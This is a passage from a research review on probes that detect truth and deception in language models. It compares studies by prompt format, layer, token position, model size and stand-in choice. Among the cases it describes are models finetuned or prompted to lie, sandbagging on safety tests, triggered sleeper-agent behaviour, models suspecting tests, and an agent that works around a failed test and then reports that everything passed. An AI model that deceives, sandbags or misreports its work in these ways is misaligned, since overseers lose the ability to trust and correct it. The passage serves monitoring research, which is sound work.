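The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still separated lies from honest answers fairly well and that its threshold was badly placed. Finetuning may not have caused this drop. When Cooney prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, the probe's balanced accuracy was just as poor, at 0.50. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so finetuning probably did cause that probe's decline.

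These results weaken the assumption that narrow finetuning always leaves a signal that is easy for a probe to find. Cooney's finetuning was also narrow, using about 2,000 generated questions per behaviour plus some ordinary trivia, yet it made one probe much less accurate. However, the lies were about the model's own knowledge and behaviour, which may be harder to probe than sums or capital cities.

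Casademunt and colleagues tested models whose false answers come from their developer's training. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking often make false statements about topics censored in China, such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers trained a probe on unrelated facts, using 306 pairs in which the same sentence appeared once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. On the smaller model, the probe detected false answers about as well as the model did when asked to judge them. On the larger model, the probe did worse than the model.

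A truth signal can therefore survive a developer's full training process, and a probe not trained on the censored topics can still detect it. But the researchers left out partly true responses and preferred questions that the models sometimes answered correctly. Like Alice's prompts, this selects for knowledge the model has kept. A more direct test of the objection would train several copies of a model to give the same false answers, some with one trigger word, some with many different triggers, and some in every context. It would then apply the original model's probe to each copy.

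## How much do prompt wording, token position and layer affect comparisons between models?

Researchers usually probe base models on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Chat models often receive the same statement inside an instruction or a chat template, which adds special markers between the turns of a conversation. A difference in probe accuracy between the two could then come from the input rather than from chat training.

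Du and colleagues avoided this problem by giving base and chat models the same text. This may still not be entirely fair, because chat models have learned to respond to requests, and a bare statement is an unusual input for them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which studies models' answers instead of their activations, raises the same concern, so the researchers retested 21 chat models with questions in each model's own template. A probing study could also test chat models in their own templates and report those results alongside the ones from the shared text.

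### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much adding a simple question to the prompt changes a probe's results in four Llama and Gemma chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models read each statement either alone or with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it.

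Their six factual tasks start with statements about where one city is, then add negation, pairs of facts, and finally counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Three arithmetic tasks use equations with one, two or three operations. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they probed at every layer.

Probes trained with and without the question had low cosine similarity, close to zero for the simplest factual tasks. Probes trained with differently worded questions were much more similar. But two probes can have low cosine similarity and still work on each other's data, as the sycophancy experiments showed, so transfer is the better test. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to statements with the question, performance on single facts and their negations dropped at a few layers and then recovered. Performance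 dropped more on the harder factual tasks.

On arithmetic, the drop was large in the layers where correctness first becomes readable from bare equations, but it shrank in later layers, probably because the signal develops later with the question. With bare equations of one or two operations, the signal appears abruptly at a particular layer, whereas with the question it builds up gradually and peaks only in the final layers. A probe trained on bare equations therefore fails in the middle layers partly because any probe would find little signal there. If researchers gave a base model bare equations, gave a chat model the question, and probed both at a middle layer, the chat model could look worse at arithmetic even if the two were equally good.

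Including the question also helped some probes work on other tasks. Probes trained on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on simple facts when both tasks included the question, but much less well when neither did. In the Gemma models, it mainly improved probes trained on the harder factual tasks. No wording made probes trained on simple facts reliable on the counting tasks.

### Is it the wording or the position?

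Adding "Answer:" changes both the wording and the token position, because the probe now reads a token after the statement instead of the full stop at its end. Poulis and colleagues ran controls that help separate the two effects. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" gave directions very similar to those for bare statements. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright.") but keeping "Answer:" still changed the directions considerably, though less than the real question did.

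Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation at a point where the model is about to answer. The question itself adds to the change. It also seems to account for the better transfer between tasks, since the meaningless sentence didn't improve transfer.

Chat templates usually end with markers that open the assistant's reply, so a probe on the last token of a templated prompt reads one of these markers, while a probe on a bare statement reads its full stop. Counting tokens back from the end doesn't reliably match positions across models either. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the marker opening the reply takes up several tokens in Llama but is short in Gemma, so the third token from the end can have a different function in each.

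### Instructions to lie

An instruction to lie changes the input even more than a neutral question does. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" after telling them to be honest, telling them to be dishonest, or giving neither instruction. They probed two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but no base models.

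The models followed the instruction to lie to very different degrees. On simple affirmative statements, it reduced Llama's accuracy from 97% to 10% and Gemma's from 98% to 16%. Mistral 7B, which the researchers tested but did not probe, still gave the right answer 92% of the time. The same prompt can thus produce lies in one model and mostly honest answers in another, which would make comparing their probes meaningless.

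In Llama and Gemma, linear probes could predict the "True" or "False" answer under all three instructions, with accuracy on simple statements peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. This doesn't show whether the probes detect truth or the answer the model is about to give, because Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction. The instruction to lie reverses every label, but reversing the labels only multiplies a linear probe's weights by −1, which doesn't change its accuracy.

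They also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Llama, the average features under honest and dishonest instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under honest and neutral instructions stayed close. Some individual features were active under one instruction but not the other.

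But these averages combine true and false statements, so they show that the instruction affects the model but don't show that its truth direction has flipped. If an instruction only added the same vector to every activation, all of a probe's scores would shift by the same amount, which would move the averages but leave the probe's AUROC unchanged.

### Retraining the probe for each prompt

Retraining the probe for each prompt can itself create differences between prompts. Jayabahu showed this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and the model should reveal it to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could learn to track either one, as could a probe trained only on Alice's prompts in the quirky models.

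Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, training probes on ally cases and testing them on rival cases. A single probe, trained on one reference prompt and then left unchanged, had an AUROC of 0.875 to 1.000 across all the versions. New probes trained separately for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986 on the same examples, although both were perfect on held-out ally cases. This suggests that the low scores come from differences between the probes rather than from prompts reversing the model's representation of truth.

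Retrained probes sometimes do better than unchanged ones. In a harder version of the game, a Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes carried over from the simple game scored as low as 0.282, while retrained ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of probe, and training on honest and deceptive cases together when labels are available.

A prompt can also indicate the label. In the role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues, every false reply at first came with a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and every true reply came with the default assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt alone. Many of the probes failed when the researchers put the true and false replies under the same role-play prompt. A model that appears easy to probe when the prompt indicates the label may just represent its instructions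 clearly.

### Added context

Text that supplies background information has similar effects. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage. For each statement, they computed a "truth vector" by subtracting the activation before the false completion from the activation before the true one. They measured how much the passage rotated this vector and changed its size.

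In early layers, the vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular. They were most alike near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral, but only between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, SmolLM3 and Qwen3. A comparison at layer 15 would therefore measure the larger models near their peak similarity and the smaller ones before theirs. In the final layer, averaged over eight datasets, context increased the size of the vector by about 15% in Llama, 10% in SmolLM3, under 5% in Qwen3 and almost nothing in Mistral. Relevant passages could generally be distinguished from random text by the angle between the vectors in the two larger models, and by vector size in the two smaller ones.

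However, neither measure depends on which completion is true. Swapping the labels for a statement would change the sign of both its vectors but leave the angle between them and the ratio of their sizes unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues measured how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, and that difference may or may not follow truth.

Trained probes provide more direct evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), which applied three probing methods to four models, reports that even irrelevant context noticeably shifted a statement's position along the truth direction. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on bare statements transferred fairly well to short conversations that ended in a lie, but less well when the lie came earlier. A base model tested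 on single sentences therefore has an easier task than a chat model tested on whole conversations.

### Which layer to compare

In 2022, Burns and colleagues probed the last layer by default. This suits an encoder finetuned on a labelled task, where the last layer feeds the classifier, better than a decoder, where the last layer is used to predict the next token. Later work on decoders mostly uses middle layers, so some of the apparent progress since GPT-J could come from a better choice of layer.

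Very early layers are a poor choice too. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation came from a direction that reverses under negation and how much came from a general direction that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 9%. The shares were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and the general direction had the larger share by layer 16. The two-dimensional structure that Bürger and colleagues described may therefore be more a stage in the model's processing than a fixed property of the model.

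The same layer number can be at a different relative depth in two models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42. The table shows the probe accuracy that Long and colleagues reported using the honest instruction and the method of Bürger and colleagues.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 in both models | 82.6% | 57.5% |
| Half depth (layers 16 and 21) | 82.6% | 82.5% |
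| Layer 28 in both models | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Best of the first 32 layers (17 and 26) | 83.6% | 86.1% |

With the same models and data, Llama leads Gemma by 25 points at layer 16, ties with it at half depth, and trails it by 4 points at layer 28.

Choosing the best layer for each model inflates the scores if researchers choose it on the test data, especially when they try many layers on a small dataset. Some studies instead choose the layer where true and false statements differ most relative to the variation within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen on one task may be a poor choice for another.

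Layers are easier to match between base and chat versions of the same model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the best layer was the same in both versions for every model family tested. But probe performance fell more sharply in the later layers of the base models, so comparing the versions at a late layer would make chat training look more helpful than it is.

### Which token to read

The choice of token can also reverse the ranking of models. Sadeghi and Becker probed three chat models on TruthfulQA, without a chat template, and varied the layer and how they combined tokens. The table shows AUROC. The last three rows use only part of the test data and a layer a little under halfway through each model.

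| What the probe reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, one-eighth depth | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| Last token, half depth | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| Last token, seven-eighths depth | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Last token, main layer | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| Average over the answer's tokens | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Highest-scoring token in the answer | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

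Llama has the highest AUROC at one-eighth depth and the lowest at half depth. Its lead of 0.065 over Gemma at one-eighth depth is clear, but its lead over Qwen there and all the differences at half depth might be due to chance. Llama also leads by about 0.04 when the probe scores every token and keeps the highest score. A probe trained only on last tokens does worse when used this way, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found, but Llama seems to lose less than the other two models. From three-eighths depth onwards, no model's AUROC varied by more than 0.04 between layers, so the choice of layer matters much less after the very early ones.

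In an analysis of 2,000 deception probes, the wording of the training instructions explained far more of the variation in AUROC than the layer or the choice of tokens did. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained the probes to tell whether a model had received an honest or a dishonest instruction, then tested them on deceptive replies. In Gemma-2-9B, wording explained 70.6% of the variation, layer 2.7% and token choice 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0%, 5.8% and 0.3%.

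These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. They tried dozens of instruction pairs, some about specific kinds of deception, but for Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31. Those layers are all around or beyond the middle, where the choice of layer usually matters least. The result is good evidence that training prompts matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that researchers can safely pick any layer.

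When models write their own replies, the last token may come long after the answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that repetition and changes of subject often make the final token's activation noisy, and that using the activation at the end of the first sentence instead improves AUROC. Probing the last token would therefore lower scores more for models that ramble than for models that stop after answering. However, in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the overall trends in base, chat and reasoning models were similar at three token positions around the answer, though the scores could still differ between positions.

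### What has to match

DeBERTa's 78.5% with CCS and Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.96 on TruthfulQA differ in almost every choice that affects the score, so they can't show which model represents truth more clearly. Before comparing two results, it's worth checking that the following match:

- the dataset, including the proportion of true items and whether the models wrote the text themselves;
- the prompt, or else two sets of results, one with shared text and one with each model's usual format;
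- the token, matched by its function (such as the end of the statement or the start of the reply) and not by its distance from the end;
- the rule for choosing the layer, with the choice made on separate data or fixed in advance as a share of the model's depth;
- the type of probe, its training examples and its labels, including whether the researchers retrained it for each model or prompt;
- the metric, such as accuracy or AUROC;
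- the baseline, meaning a wording floor for any probe and also random directions for methods without labels.

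## Which models best stand in for frontier systems?

Almost all the models compared so far have public weights. Most frontier models don't, so outside researchers can read these models' replies but not their activations. They have to probe other models and hope the results carry over. Whether the results carry over depends on which properties of frontier models affect a probe and which of the available models share those properties.

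### What a stand-in should share with the frontier

The leading models of late 2026 are large decoders that predict the next token. After chat training, they go through extensive reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with checkable answers. They write out long reasoning before replying, work as agents that use tools over many steps, and sometimes detect that a scenario is a test.

Architecture and chat training both affect probing results. Encoders and decoders use the last token differently. In the Llama models that Ying and colleagues tested, chat training moved sycophantic answers further from ordinary falsehoods.

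Reinforcement learning may have a larger effect. Jayabahu cites experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) on four models, in which the average AUROC of probes on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, although the training never targeted the probes. Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals suggests that the truth signal may have remained even though the probes failed. One model in the game had learned from rewards to always give rivals the wrong answer. Probes trained only on ally cases, where the true answer is also the required one, scored close to 0 at the final layer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The signal was still present after reinforcement learning, but the ally-only probes had learned to track the required answer.

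Written reasoning affects how useful a probe looks next to other monitors. Cooney compared probes with a language model that read the whole transcript, including any written reasoning, and judged whether the other model had lied. On Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no separate reasoning, this judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.53, against 0.84 for the Apollo probe. On GLM-5.1, a large reasoning model, the judge scored 0.98 and the probe 0.91. A study that used only Llama would conclude that probes are far better than reading the transcript, while on most reasoning models the opposite was true. (None of the models had instructions to hide its lies in its reasoning, which would make the judge's task harder.)

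Parameter count is a poor guide to how close a model is to the frontier. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Cooney lists Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from 2024, at 14; Qwen3.5-4B, a recent reasoning model, at 27; and Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, at 54. By this measure, Qwen3.5-4B is a closer match for frontier systems than Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than 17 times as large.

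Training a smaller model on a frontier model's outputs doesn't guarantee a good stand-in either. Casademunt and colleagues considered a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It had picked up R1's style of reasoning, but they left it out because it made false statements about censored topics, the behaviour they wanted to study, much less often than R1 did.

### Deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B

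Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test of a deception probe on a large chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, introduced the method that Cooney calls the Apollo probe.

Each training example combined a simple factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. Each statement appeared under both instructions, and the probe had to predict which one the model had received. Natarajan and colleagues explain that the researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the training text included "The blue whale is the..." but not the part that makes the statement true or false. The probe therefore learned to detect an intention to deceive more than the falsity of a claim. A reply's score is the average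 of the probe's scores for its tokens.

The researchers tested the probe on three kinds of scenario that looked nothing like the training data:

- role-playing dialogues, in which the model's character may lie;
- insider trading, in which the model plays a trading bot, trades on a confidential tip against company policy, and then has to answer its boss's question about whether it had inside information;
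- sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly on multiple-choice safety tests.

The published AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. For practical monitoring, AUROC matters less than the share of deceptive replies the probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

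Cooney could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the ordinary replies, but the probe classifies each reply by its average score. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing dialogues fell to 73.2%, so the probe missed more than a quarter of the deceptive replies instead of 4%. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so the error doesn't affect them.

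### Does size or the dataset explain the failures in smaller models?

In August 2026, an independent researcher tried a similar method on five Llama and Gemma chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and got much worse results. The researcher fed the small models the replies that Llama-3.3-70B had generated in the three scenarios. For each model, the researcher trained one probe per scenario, at the same relative depth as in the original study, and tested each probe on the other two scenarios.

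When probes were tested on held-out examples from the scenario they were trained on, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. When they were tested on a different scenario, the average over 30 tests was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so they tended to rank deceptive replies below honest ones. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

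The two studies used different training data as well as different model sizes, so their results don't establish that only large models have a general representation of deception. The original probe learned from plain facts under two instructions, while each small-model probe learned from a single scenario and could rely on that scenario's quirks. Even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 within the sandbagging data, which suggests that something superficial in those replies reveals the label. The small models were also reading lies that another model had written, and a model can read a lie without intending to deceive.

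Results from Natarajan and colleagues help distinguish between these explanations. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with the original instructions and tested them on replies Gemma itself had written. The table shows two of their results alongside those of the other two studies.

| Model | Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Facts with honest or deceptive instructions | The three scenarios | 0.96–0.999 |
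| Gemma-2-9B | Facts with honest or deceptive instructions | Sandbagging | 0.518 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts with honest or deceptive instructions | Convincing a user of a falsehood about itself | 0.984 |
| Five models, 1B–9B | One scenario | Same scenario | 0.88–0.91 |
| Five models, 1B–9B | One scenario | Another scenario | 0.468 on average |

The two Gemma rows show that the kind of lie can greatly affect how well a probe works, even within a single small model. Across Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets, AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Yet when they trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Even a 9-billion-parameter model therefore separates honest from deceptive replies clearly, but the direction that separates them varies from one dataset to another.

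The sandbagging result is the best evidence that size matters too, because the same training recipe scored 0.518 on Gemma and at least 0.96 on Llama. However, the models come from different developers and wrote different replies. The gap was much smaller when Cooney tested both models on prompted lies about trivia, where the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.77 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 on Llama-3.3-70B.

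Size has a steady but modest effect when the training and test data match. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured it on 20 base models. Their truth dataset pairs statements that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the US military a person served in. With a million training examples, the probe's error on the Qwen2.5 models followed

1 − AUROC ≈ 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

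where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.90 at 7 billion parameters and 0.94 at 72 billion. In the August 2026 replication, AUROC on held-out role-playing dialogues similarly rose from 0.863 to 0.936 between the 1-billion and 8-billion Llama models. These gains are far smaller than the drop of more than 0.4 between scenarios.

Probes on large models can also fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of lie. On one set of lies in *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for lie detectors, a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of only 0.12. The choice of dataset therefore explains most of the failures across scenarios, and size probably explains some of the rest. Training probes on each of the three scenarios in Llama-3.3-70B and testing them on the other two would help settle how much each factor matters, but nobody seems to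 have published that test.

### Newer tests on larger and reasoning models

*Liars' Bench* uses lies that models produce themselves, for different reasons and about different subjects. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a separate set of lies, including fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The probe in the last column was trained on other examples from the test dataset and read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

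| Kind of lie | Logistic regression, 20% depth | Logistic regression, 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last row shows the kind of lie on which Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies told in response to harmful requests are mixed up with the model's tendency to refuse. Reversing a probe that scores 0.13 would give 0.87, but a developer would need labelled lies of that kind to know to reverse it. More complex probes did not reliably help. On Gemma-2-27B, most probes trained on other lies also scored near or below chance on three of the four datasets.

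Other teams have found the same pattern. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection contest, each of the five linear probes significantly reversed honest and deceptive replies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) instead finetuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Combining more datasets didn't help, though it did in the truth-probing experiments with 41 datasets.

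Size mattered more when Hopkins and colleagues asked models directly whether a reply was a lie. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without finetuning, while small models scored near chance. A study of small models might therefore suggest that detecting lies requires a trained detector, although a larger model can do it when asked. However, a model that was hiding a lie might not answer honestly.

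Tests of the most capable open models have so far mainly used prompted lies. In Cooney's comparison of 31 models, the rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the four detectors, which leaves many exceptions. For example, the Apollo probe scored 0.95 on GLM-4.7 but 0.84 on the more capable Kimi-K2.6, lower than its 0.89 on the far smaller Qwen3.5-4B. A single model, large or small, is therefore not enough to represent the frontier.

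### Does the model believe otherwise?

Large chat models can produce falsehoods that resemble the ones developers worry about, such as a false statement to a manager that hides a broken rule. But a falsehood is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, which gets harder to establish as models get better at recognising artificial situations.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* examines this problem using Google's own models. The researchers showed them prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and asked whether such prompts were likely in real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated most of the prompts much less plausible than real ones. When asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In one scenario, it played a secret service agent lying to the president and described the character's stiff posture and hidden rush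 of adrenaline as a novelist would, so a deception probe that did not flag this response might be working correctly.

For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, most MASK prompts were not much less plausible than real ones. That makes it less like a frontier model but arguably a better test subject, since it may respond as if the scenario were real. However, in a different test, where a user wanted help with a biological weapon and would accept only a single letter as an answer, Gemma often chose a wrong answer and then said it had done so deliberately, so these answers were hardly attempts to deceive.

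A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, it was very hard to talk out of this identity. By contrast, one request to stop role-playing almost always brought it out of a MASK character. If Gemini sincerely took itself to be Qwen, then it would be a mistake to label its claim to be Qwen as a lie, and a probe that correctly classified the claim as honest would be marked wrong.

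Such mistakes can put a low limit on any detector's score. Cooney checked the answer key for the hazardous questions in *Liars' Bench*, using replies from Llama-3.3-70B. An AI checker disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If all of these labels were wrong, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77, because it would classify 34% of the supposed lies as honest and 13% of the supposedly honest replies as lies. Similarly, about 25% of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when a second model reviewed them.

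Llama-3.3-70B is a particularly poor stand-in for studying lies about a model's own behaviour. When Cooney asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, it falsely reported having them 17.5% to 20% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% for two recent Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. If a model can't report its own behaviour accurately, its false statements about itself may be errors rather than lies, in which case a probe has no hidden knowledge to find.

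Finetuning a model to lie gives researchers more control, but the model may only learn to repeat false statements by reflex. Cooney surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they believed anything different from what they said. Cooney's own models reason about a hidden belief before denying it, and the belief also affected tasks outside the training data. Models that believed they knew the user's gender acted on that belief in 60% to 78% of new situations where it was relevant. Such behaviour is better evidence of belief than a denial alone, but this method favours beliefs that the model writes down, which are also the easiest to detect.

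These models may also lie more narrowly than a strategic deceiver would. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained mid-sized models on plausible but false reasoning that the models had generated themselves. This usually affected other behaviour in nearly the same way as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to little dishonesty elsewhere. The researchers suggest that general deception may require agency, lasting private information and practice at concealment.

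Agents may offer better evidence of belief because they act as well as talk. If a coding agent's log shows a failed test, and the agent works around the failure before reporting that everything passed, its actions suggest it knew the test had failed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* calls this approach promising but warns that naturally occurring cases can be even harder to label. An agent may report success because it learned during training that confident reports earn rewards, without any plan to mislead the reader.

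### Probes that developers run on their own models

Developers can read their own models' activations, so they don't need stand-ins. Anthropic reported an early success in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger in the prompt made them do something harmful. Its researchers derived a probe from two answers, "yes" and "no", to a generic question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe detected harmful behaviour across several models, triggers and training methods.

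Anthropic attributed this to how prominently the sleeper agents represented whether a prompt would trigger the behaviour, and left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect. The result resembles that of CCS in task-finetuned models, where finetuning had made the answer unusually prominent. According to Cooney, researchers at Anthropic later found that Apollo-style probes worked poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One possible explanation was that more capable models are harder to probe, but among Cooney's 31 open models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to probe, at least for prompted lies.

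Developers also use activations for purposes other than truth probing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and the internal representations behind destructive actions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, covers probes for detecting misuse. Both show that developers can run probes on frontier models at scale, but they do not establish how accurately a probe would detect false statements.

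Work on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why access to activations matters for tests of honesty. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic placed the model in a scenario that tempted it to blackmail an engineer, and translated its activations into text. Opus refused and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translated activations suggested that it suspected one. Such translations can be wrong, but if this one was right, outside researchers who read only the transcript would have taken the refusal as evidence of how the model behaves in real situations. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and then examined its deception and sycophancy. Outside researchers can attempt this only on open models.

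### Comparing the candidates

The table compares five kinds of model against the properties listed at the start of this section. The entries describe typical cases, and individual models differ.

| Property | Finetuned encoders | Base decoders | Models finetuned to lie | Mid-size chat models | Large open reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
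| Large scale | No | Some | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Chat training | No | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | No | No | Depends on the original model | Some | Yes |
| Long written reasoning | No | No | Some | Some | Yes |
| Works as an agent | No | No | Rarely | To some extent | Yes |
| Notices tests | No | Unlikely | Little evidence | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Evidence of what the model believes | Weak | Fair for familiar facts | Good if the design preserves the right answer | Fair | Often weak |
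| Cost of controlled experiments | Low | Low to high | Moderate | Low | High |

Finetuned encoders have very little in common with frontier systems, but they are still useful for studying how architecture and task finetuning affect probing results, and why early methods such as CCS worked in the cases where they did.

Base decoders are best for questions about pretraining, such as when a truth direction appears and how it changes with size. They may also help developers plan probes for larger models. Wu and Wei fitted their formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error of the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. They also found that larger models need far fewer labeled examples. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best score, while the largest needed 240.

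This is the best argument for small models as stand-ins, but it has limits. The largest Qwen2.5 model had an error of only 0.056, so a prediction that is wrong by 0.02 is off by more than a third. The trend also varies by family. Doubling the size reduced the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by 7% in Ministral-3, so outsiders can't apply one family's formula to a closed model in another. The training and test examples also came from the same datasets, whereas deception probes fail worst when the kind of lie changes.

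Models finetuned to lie are useful for testing whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's output. In quirky models, for instance, researchers know that the model still has the right answer. Models finetuned to lie also help measure how often a detector misses a hidden behaviour, because researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model. A high score on these models is weaker evidence that a detector will catch lies that emerge from ordinary training.

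Mid-size chat models are the most practical choice for developing methods. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, found that instruction wording had a strong effect in Gemma-2-9B and almost the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Findings about method may therefore transfer to larger models more reliably than specific accuracy figures do. Mid-size models are also small enough for researchers to repeat a test with different prompts, layers and kinds of lie before trying it on a larger model.

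Large open reasoning models are the best overall match for frontier systems, and the right choice for estimating how well a monitor might work on one. However, they are expensive, and it is uncertain what they believe. Casademunt and colleagues offer a way to reduce this uncertainty by studying falsehoods that come from a developer's ordinary training, where the models sometimes reveal that they know better. They also found censorship in DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which were too large for them to run the methods that need access to weights or activations. Probing these three models on censored topics, with probes trained on several unrelated kinds of lie, would come closer to the frontier case than most published tests.
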